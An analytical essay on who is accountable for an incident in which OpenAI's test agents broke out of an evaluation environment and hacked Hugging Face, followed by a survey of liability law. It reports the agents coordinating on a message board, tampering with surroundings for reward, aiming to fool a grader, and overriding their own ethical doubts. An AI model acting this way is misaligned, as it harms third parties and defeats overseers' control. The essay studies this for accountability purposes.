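The repair closed one gap in the environment but did not change the models' habit of looking for gaps. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". This was under-attribution by the people best placed to avoid it. If someone had asked in early July what the models would do next, as well as how they had got in, the case for restarting would have looked much weaker.

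OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Yet a team had seen agents using one in May, and responders had found one on 27 June. These facts had not reached the people in the company who needed them. That may excuse an individual leader, but not the organisation, whose leaders were responsible for making sure such warnings reached them.

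The delay may also have made the model's behavior worse. OpenAI trained the experimental model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by tampering with their surroundings, and that they probed those surroundings more often as one training run went on. Carrying on after the warning in May therefore left the gap open and gave the model more opportunities to learn that going out of bounds was rewarded.

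OpenAI had also run the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called this "totally normal" in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Measuring full ability is a good reason to remove the filters but a poor reason not to monitor the tests, since a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered a model's score. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

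The on-call staff of 27 June are the easiest people to blame, because theirs is the only bad advice that OpenAI describes, and they could become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI has not said whether anyone had told them about the sighting in May, or whether they had the authority to stop a run. It has since introduced a rule that responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If no such rule existed in June, the people who designed OpenAI's incident response have at least as much to explain as the staff on duty that Saturday.

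### Did the agents go rogue?

OpenAI's first statement did not use the word "rogue", but a headline such as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* gave readers the impression that it had. The word is partly accurate, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But it also suggests a sudden rebellion, and readers who picture one will wonder why the agents rebelled and are unlikely to ask why the tests were still running after earlier warnings.

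This is mostly good for OpenAI, which looks unlucky instead of careless. It may also gain from the publicity, since breaking into another company shows that its model is powerful. A security researcher in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* called OpenAI "completely reckless" and complained that it was using the incident for marketing.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. In his view, the system had simply cheated. This explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face and not, say, a bank. Hugging Face might have had something useful for the test they had been given. It also draws attention back to the people who set the test. Woodward called letting the agents get so far "probably slightly reckless".

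Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, and later evidence counts against the first half of his remark. METR found that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible under that rule. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

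Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a grader that they believed would check whether they had used the permitted flaw. OpenAI had never installed that check. An agent could have passed by handing in the answer it already had, so the break-in did not help with the task OpenAI had set.

If people accept that the system did what it was asked, they will examine the request rather than why the agents ignored its limits. OpenAI might then conclude that it only needs to write clearer instructions. Woodward's description therefore puts more blame on OpenAI for how it used the model than for how it developed it.

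Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call the agents "rogue" if that meant they had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malicious goals of their own. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

The transcripts fit this description better than Woodward's. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Others saw the same activity and refused to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Such refusals were uncommon. METR examined 533 agents that were already on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. The agents wrote these passages while deciding what to do,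 which makes them better evidence than the after-the-fact "confession" from PocketOS's coding agent, though still imperfect.

The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further and argues that people who play down the story of a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. A misaligned AI is one that pursues something other than what its developers intended. The post is right that the agents' behaviour needs its own explanation. Better containment during the test would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have explained why hundreds of agents tried to break out.

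Hobbhahn's description, however, reveals little about OpenAI's staff. He compares what the agents did with what the company intended, and nobody intended the break-in. By 7 July, what the company had reason to expect mattered more than what it intended. On its own, his description favours OpenAI, but he also told Stokel-Walker, "You’re building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

### "AI model hazards"

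Nguyen and colleagues object to the terms "rogue" and "misaligned". They argue that a model has no intentions or knowledge of its own and that its outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". An investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved therefore risks helping the company defend itself, because the question shifts the discussion from who did what on 27 June to a new and difficult technical problem on which the company is the leading expert.

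Their report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy proposes the term *AI model hazards* instead. The term covers ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which companies can be held to account. An investigator using this term would treat OpenAI much like a chemical company that ignored a pressure alarm, and would ask who saw the alarm, what the rules required and who decided to restart the plant.

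This description deals with the decisions in the table better than the other three do. It favours anyone trying to hold OpenAI responsible, including Hugging Face, and it does not need a theory of machine agency. It also fits a test that OpenAI ran afterwards. The choice of safeguards evidently mattered a great deal, because when the company gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

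But Nguyen and colleagues, like Rehak, go too far in treating whatever a model does as a human decision, since nobody at OpenAI decided that it should attack Hugging Face. Investigators who ignore the model's behaviour will also miss some of the human decisions behind it. To find out whether OpenAI was careless in training, they have to know that the training rewarded cheating, which they can learn only by studying what the model did. No outsider has checked how the behaviour arose, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

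Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". That is fair if it means OpenAI had not yet tried its strongest controls, but the controls it had tried lasted about a day.

The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, makes a similar argument without relying on the law. He calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He mainly criticizes OpenAI for giving isolated agents access to a shared component connected to the network, when security engineers have known for decades to expect any such isolation to fail.

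He is right about the design, but how strong an enclosure has to be depends on what is inside it. A company that thinks it is enclosing a clumsy program will build a weaker enclosure than one that knows it has hundreds of persistent agents willing to help one another escape. On 7 July, OpenAI did not understand which of these it had, partly because it had treated the earlier events as an ordinary security problem. An account that leaves out the AI may therefore make the next laboratory more likely to repeat the mistake, since its engineers could fix the network and still not study the model.

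Hobbhahn's description is compatible with that of Nguyen and colleagues. The agents did something their instructions ruled out, and OpenAI's staff had seen enough to expect more trouble from them. Calling a model "misaligned" helps a company only if people take the misalignment to be bad luck. OpenAI trained the model, so it also has to explain why the model was misaligned.

### Did OpenAI launder its agency?

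OpenAI's statements changed between July and late August, and they need separate verdicts.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, two days after the alert. It wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It admitted deliberately switching off some safeguards, but did not mention the sightings in May and June, or the outage and restart two weeks earlier.

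This comes close to agency laundering under Rubel, Castro and Pham's five conditions. OpenAI was responsible for the test, and the models were part of the explanation. By describing the environment as highly isolated and the attack as unprecedented, the company implied that it had taken good precautions and that something extraordinary had defeated them. A reader would not have guessed that agents had escaped from the same environment before, so she would not have known to ask about the restart. During that time, OpenAI failed to give a proper account of its part.

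OpenAI's best defence is that it was still finding out what had happened. It called its findings preliminary, and different teams knew different parts of what had happened. But some people at OpenAI must have known about the July outage, because the company had reported a flaw to the software supplier on 6 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July and said the company was still investigating. The next week Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, while OpenAI added a short list of updates that still left out the earlier warnings. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) draws this contrast in its title.

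OpenAI had promised a full report, however, and it delivered one after five weeks. Along with the report, it published a post that accepts several failures as its own:

- It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred".
- It listed among the causes "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs".
- It accepted that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".
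- It acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests.

The charge of laundering fails for the August documents, because readers can learn from these admissions that there were human decisions to ask about. Nguyen and colleagues built most of their case against OpenAI from the company's own disclosures. Press coverage also changed emphasis within days, as in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

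The post's warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" is accurate about the break-in, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that no human was responsible. The technical report attributes the incident partly to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages between agents, but OpenAI's staff had come across those messages twice by 7 July.

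OpenAI has mostly failed to give reasons for its staff's decisions. Its report describes the agents' actions almost minute by minute but covers the restart in a single sentence: "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." It does not say who approved the restart, what that person knew, or why the on-call staff thought it was safe to let the earlier run continue. A company can have good grounds for not naming junior employees, but it could still explain their reasoning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings, so it may yet do this.

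### The investigations

Nguyen and colleagues report that by 3 November the incident was a subject of inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Hugging Face seems less interested in blame. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Intent matters for some legal questions, but a company can be careless without being malicious.

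Authorities with the power to demand evidence can investigate further than METR could. They can ask for the messages that staff exchanged on 27 June, the approval for the restart, and whatever the team that saw the message board in May wrote down and sent to others. They can also ask for the training records, which would show when OpenAI could first have noticed that its model was learning to cheat in this way.

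Investigators will need witnesses as well as documents. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI has fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, and they find this "telling". The firings would be telling if the company made them because of those alarms, since employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to explain what happened in May and June. Investigators can start by asking the three researchers what they warned about and whom they told.

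## How does the law treat the claim that the AI did it?

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred companies sued in civil court from defending themselves by claiming that an AI system acted on its own. That should prevent OpenAI from using this defense if someone sues it there for harm from the Hugging Face break-in. Other laws block the same excuse by denying AI systems any legal standing, or by making manufacturers pay for defective products even if they were careful. American hacking law may not cover the break-in, however, because it requires a person who intended it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have done so.

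### The defence that California forbids

California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Maggy Krell, the assembly member behind the bill, had in mind cases where AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

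The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under AB 316, the manufacturer of Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop and knocked over a child, could not defend itself by saying that the dog chose to gallop. But it could still argue that the child had tripped before the dog reached him, that nobody could have foreseen the galloping, or that the parents were partly at fault because they had removed the padding. The statute expressly preserves these kinds of arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Senators clarified this with amendments in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

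The argument about foreseeability matters most, because it allows defendants to claim a responsibility gap again. A manufacturer cannot blame its AI, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. That is reasonable, since a court can check the claim against the manufacturer's test results. The argument about other people's fault is more worrying, because a company can still blame the nearest human, and AB 316 does nothing to protect a safety driver or a clerk from becoming a moral crumple zone.

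AB 316 doesn't create a new duty. California already held people responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care, and a plaintiff still has to prove that lack of care. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument about its chatbot without any such statute. So the ban probably saves plaintiffs time more often than it changes who wins. Witnesses can still describe exactly what the AI system did, as long as the defendant doesn't offer the description as a complete excuse.

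### Why not let people sue the AI?

A *legal person* can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and some people have proposed the same status for AI. Idaho ruled this out by statute in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These statutes also deny legal personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. None of the three laws settles who should pay when an AI system hurts someone.

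Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm the system causes, and the developer liable if a defect in the design caused it. This would rule out the excuse that the AI did it, but it is questionable to have an injured person start with the owner or user, because the user often knows the least about the system and has the least power to change it.

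The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient, which is unnecessary because a legislature can decide whether victims should have to sue an AI system without guessing whether it is conscious. A company is a legal person even though it has no feelings, and having feelings doesn't make a newborn baby liable for anything.

*Of, for, and by the people* (2017) makes the main case against legal personhood for robots. Joanna Bryson, who has long argued that people should treat robots as tools, wrote it with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The three warned that owners would use this status to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue a robot with no assets.

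There is a precedent in the collapse of the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the British courts held that the debts belonged to the council alone because it was a separate legal person, so the governments that had controlled it did not have to pay.

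The law can require insurance for a machine without making the machine a legal person, as most countries do with cars. A supporter of personhood might suggest that every electronic person be required to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance. This would help victims, but personhood would add nothing to it. Even with insurance, the person who chose the robot's task would no longer be the defendant, so the court would have less reason to ask her why she chose it.

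### An agent in the older sense

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California, depends on this meaning, which is much older than the software one.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. All of the companies turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers did the hiring.

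In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. According to Mobley's complaint, the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which is a traditional part of hiring, rather than just applying criteria that employers had typed in. Lin saw no good reason to treat this work differently because software did it, and thought that doing so could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she let Mobley seek other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

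Lin's reasoning avoids both over-attribution and under-attribution. She took the software's part in the decisions seriously, which is why Workday might have to answer for them. If Workday had persuaded her that its program was a mere tool, applicants could have sued only the employers, and each employer could have said it did not know how the program ranked people.

### Defective products in Europe

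The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product has to show the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of its rules deal with the excuses companies make for AI. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product, so "it learned that by itself" may count against the manufacturer. A manufacturer that still controls a product through software updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to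 the damage, if the claim is likely to be right but the complexity of the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

The manufacturer keeps one defence that resembles a responsibility gap. In most cases it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may remove this defence for some products. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer can't use the defence merely because its own poor testing missed the defect.

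The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Companies can't claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it. Discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim, so the directive would not have helped Derek Mobley either.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people like him with claims that depend on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. It could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European job applicant rejected by an AI system therefore has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and her own country's evidence rules. She doesn't get the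 new presumptions, which apply to harm such as a burn from a faulty smart kettle.

### The chairman who resists "anthropomorphizing"

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices without proving that anyone intended harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies had claimed that a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

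Ferguson thought the FTC could use its existing powers, perhaps including those over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. He did not want new laws yet. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that, within days, reports confirmed the agency had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

Two years earlier, Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, had seemed to take the opposite position when he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool to break the law. A stricter rule, he warned, risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*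 quotes the FTC repeating those words when it set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

Brinsa thinks the two positions are consistent, because in both Ferguson looks for the person who directed the tool and knew what would happen. This is mostly right. Someone who posts fake reviews with Rytr has directed the tool, as has a company that orders its own agent to probe a website. In the same dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do, so he wasn't proposing to excuse AI companies in general.

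But both positions assume that somebody asked for the harmful act. The Hugging Face agents had instructions to use one specified software flaw, and they broke into another company instead. Their audit trail would contain no order for that break-in, so Ferguson's claim about what the logs show is wrong in the most important case. He meant his remark in Austin to hold companies to account, but it is under-attribution because it reduces the developer's part to giving instructions.

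The older dissent may be more useful here than the speech. If the legal standard is "reason to know", a developer that has seen its agents break out of one test has reason to know that they may break out of the next. Ferguson applied that standard to customers' misuse and has not extended it to acts that nobody requested, but the extension would be small. For now, as Brinsa notes, Ferguson's speech is only a statement of how he would like to enforce the law.

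### A break-in without a burglar

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap in hacking law to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on the Hugging Face incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment", complete with the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

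The word matters so much because of how American law convicts companies. A company has no mind, so prosecutors normally rely on an employee's intent. If an engineer deliberately hacks a rival in the course of her work and partly for her employer's benefit, the law attributes her intent to the employer. When an AI agent does the same work, prosecutors have no employee's intent to attribute, and courts have not treated the software as having its own, so the company lacks the intent the crime requires.

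The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Even the act's provision on reckless damage requires the person to have entered intentionally. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the act "as the statute exists today". ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Kash Patel, the FBI director, has suggested that his agents will concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes.

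Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this gap in the law may be closing by itself. The first company whose agents broke into someone's system could say it hadn't known they could do that. After a third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, another one is at least "knowing". The argument is attractive, but it probably wouldn't be enough to prove intent in a criminal court. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people this year, but that doesn't make it guilty of killing them intentionally. Similarly, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that anyone meant to enter a particular system.

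AB 316 probably can't close this gap either. It removes a defence, but "no person intended this" is less a defence than a reply that the other side has failed to prove part of its case. A California lawsuit may test how much room this leaves. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law, which requires that the defendant knowingly gained access. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group is seeking no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

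Ohm told the senators that victims could still use state negligence and product liability law despite this gap, and he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he expected years of confusing decisions and recommended new legislation. He proposed letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking act when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and making both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

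Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to hold AI firms liable for their models' actions, reports Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking act to cover developers who fail to install reasonable safeguards and who knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. It would also make operators liable if they knowingly and recklessly let an agent cause damage. The same report says Murphy wants executives to face the possibility of prison.

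The bill would have courts decide who failed to guard against the break-in, which is much easier than deciding who wanted it. The words "should have known" are harder to accept in a criminal law than in a civil one, because they would let a court convict a developer who never thought about the risk. Criminal law usually reserves prison for people who were aware of what they were doing.

### Risky agents, disloyal agents

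In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale Law School professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that copyright, free speech and criminal law often make liability depend on a state of mind. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so anyone who acts through them might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards instead, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done.

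Ayres and Balkin write that the programs "are not the responsible actors", and the standards apply to the people who design, deploy and use them. So nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI system. If a bank would be liable for a cashier who gave customers false information, it should be liable when its chatbot does so.

Ayres and Balkin apply the same idea to copyright. They would have a court ask whether the company had made enough effort to reduce the risk of copying, and protect the company if it had, instead of deciding whether each output of a model copied somebody's work, which could take years. This is workable, but a court needs to know how much effort is enough, and with a new technology the companies are likely to know that better than anyone else.

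In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, draws on agency law, which governs the relationship between an agent and the person it works for, and on the economics of *principal-agent problems*. These problems arise because an agent knows things that its employer (the principal) does not, has discretion over how to do the job, and may serve someone else's interests. All three conditions apply to an AI agent that books travel. It has access to prices the customer never sees, it chooses the airline, and its developer may have a deal with one of the airlines.

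Employers manage human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, which aren't motivated by pay and may act too quickly and opaquely to supervise. He therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' actions visible to outsiders and settle who is liable for them. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports a similar proposal from US senator Mark Warner, who wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and a requirement that they operate like *fiduciaries*, who must put their clients' interests first.

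Courts would need to take care if they applied agency law directly to AI agents. An employer must generally pay for harm that its employees do in the course of their work, even if it told them not to do it. But it doesn't have to pay when a delivery driver abandons his route to rob a shop, because that is no part of his job. A company could use this limit to revive "the agent went rogue" as a legal defense. The defense should fail in the Hugging Face case, because the agents attacked to get a better result on the task OpenAI had given them. But if a customer's travel agent software did something just as strange, agency law might treat her as the principal and make her pay.

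Ayres and Balkin's approach is better for deciding a case after the harm, since it is based on what each person could reasonably have done. Kolt's is more useful for writing rules in advance. Neither requires settling whether an AI system really has intentions.

### One container, three rules

Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. He told the Associated Press that the owner never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible for the missing lock. This is a *fault rule*. The traditional common-law rule for tigers is *strict liability*, which makes the owner pay for any injuries the tiger causes even if she locked the cage properly.

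A furniture importer asks an AI agent to find out when its delayed container will leave the port. The agent finds a password that the port's terminal company left in a public file, logs into the scheduling system and moves the container to the front of the queue. The change scrambles the schedule and costs the terminal company $60,000.

Suppose the developer's tests show that the agent does something like this once per million tasks, and customers give it 20 million tasks a year. The developer can expect 20 break-ins a year, with losses of 20 × $60,000 = $1.2 million. A filter that stops the agent from using passwords it finds would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 15 of the 20. The table gives the developer's yearly costs under each rule alone, assuming the developer picks the cheaper option.

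| Rule | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter | Losses left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability | $1.2 million | $600,000 | None |
| Intent-based crime | Nothing | $300,000 | $1.2 million |

Under the fault rule, a developer without the filter is careless and pays for each victim's losses, because each can show that the filter would probably have protected it. A developer with the filter has taken reasonable care, so the five remaining victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those losses too. Under the intent-based crime, nobody is guilty, because neither the developer nor the importer wanted the agent to log in. A developer that considers only its own costs therefore leaves the filter out.

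The fault rule may work less well in practice than in the table, because victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds the test results. If only one victim in five can prove it, a developer without the filter expects to pay 0.2 × $1.2 million = $240,000. That is less than the filter costs, so the developer skips it. Rules that force companies to disclose evidence, like those in the European directive, would therefore matter as much as the standard of care.

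In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent broke in autonomously. The developer could still argue that the terminal company was careless with its password. If a jury put a quarter of the fault on the terminal company, the award would fall from $60,000 to $45,000. The importer should owe nothing under a fault rule, because it asked a reasonable question about its own container. If its manager had told the agent to get into the terminal's system by any means, prosecutors would have the human intent they now lack, and the importer would be in more trouble.

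Strict liability does best for victims in this example, but it has a drawback not shown in the table. The developer can pay the terminal company $60,000 without explaining why its agent uses passwords it finds, or why it sold the agent after seeing the test results. A trial about fault would have to examine both questions, though the developer could still avoid them by settling before its records become evidence.

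## Can an account of a harm name both the system's part and the people's?

An account of a harm can name both the system's part and the people's, because what produced the behaviour and who must answer for it are separate questions. A company can explain at length how its AI system failed without mentioning who connected the system to its customers' records. It can also blame an employee and leave out what the system did. Both accounts are incomplete, since even a full answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Describing the system's part need not take attention away from the people.

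The dental practice's AI agent deleted ten years of X-rays. If tests later show that the agent oversteps twice as often as anyone thought, the developer will have more to explain, but the owner will still have to explain why the agent had access to the backups.

Blame is a partial exception, because the more the agent did that nobody asked for, the less fair it is to blame the clerk who gave it the task. But the owner and the developer still have to give reasons.

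### What air accident investigators leave out

Aviation has kept these questions apart for decades, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and that investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Their final reports give findings, causes or contributing factors, and safety recommendations.

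The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof", and adds that identifying a cause does not imply fault. A frozen sensor and a captain's decision can both be listed as causes of the same accident. Investigations must also be separate from any proceedings about blame and "without prejudice" to them, so a finding about the sensor does not settle whether the captain was negligent. Under a similar rule, an investigator could plainly describe an AI system's part in a harm, because nobody could properly use her report to clear the people involved.

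The rule depends on who investigates. In the EU, the investigating authority may not take instructions from anybody and must be independent of the bodies that certify aircraft or license crews. Those bodies can send advisers, but the advisers may not help determine the causes. In March, ICAO (2026) announced new global standards to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. OpenAI, by contrast, mostly investigated itself after the Hugging Face break-in and chose which weeks METR could examine.

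Even independent investigators can't control how people read their reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe. It criticised Uber and the car's software but named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only her. They may have had good reasons for that decision. Still, readers can easily mistake a single "probable cause" for a verdict, so an AI inquiry would do better to list several causes without choosing a main one.

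### Companies and their directors

The point about sensors extends to agents. We already call companies *agents* without excusing the people behind them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it has states that work like beliefs and goals, and can act on them. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, much as they would explain a person's, and List thinks this gives us reason to treat the firm as a real agent. He thinks some AI systems qualify too.

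We can say that a company acted and still hold its directors responsible. On List's view, a person can be responsible for what a company does if she knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. He identifies the same roles for AI. An operator may carry out the action, an owner or regulator may authorise it, and a manufacturer or software designer may have shaped the system. Merely having some part in the system's history does not make a person responsible, just as parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do.

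List also thinks a company can be responsible over and above its members. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Holding the company responsible might have closed that gap. List argues that an AI system could one day be responsible in the same way, if it could make and act on moral judgements, had the relevant information and controlled its choices.

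The analogy is weakest here because an AI agent, unlike a company, has no money to pay a fine and no members for a court to question. List acknowledges that people make up a company but usually only design and operate an AI system. He also wrote that a large gap remained between pursuing goals and being a moral agent. For now, the analogy supports naming the system as the source of an action, but not accepting it as the party that answers for that action. When courts accepted the International Tin Council as the only debtor even though it had no money, its creditors had no legal claim against its member states.

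List would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over the responsibility. He writes that nobody should escape responsibility just because "the algorithm did it". A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability fills a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second point is a good objection to transferring blame, because signing a contract doesn't make a representative guilty of anything. But the representative can still take on a duty to give reasons and pay compensation, which is most of what victims need from the arrangement.

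### What to write down beforehand

Both questions are hard to answer without records. List discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record what a robot senses and its internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The internal state of a large language model is hard to read, and Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning can mislead investigators. But investigators can rerun a model, unlike a crashed aircraft, so a recorder for AI agents should save the model version, the instructions and the state of the surrounding software to let them replay the incident.

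Finding out who must answer for a harm requires a different kind of record. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US federal agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would list who owns the system, who can authorise changes and who reviews its performance, and would log each change and the reason for it. The dossier would be part of the record that courts examine when somebody challenges a decision.

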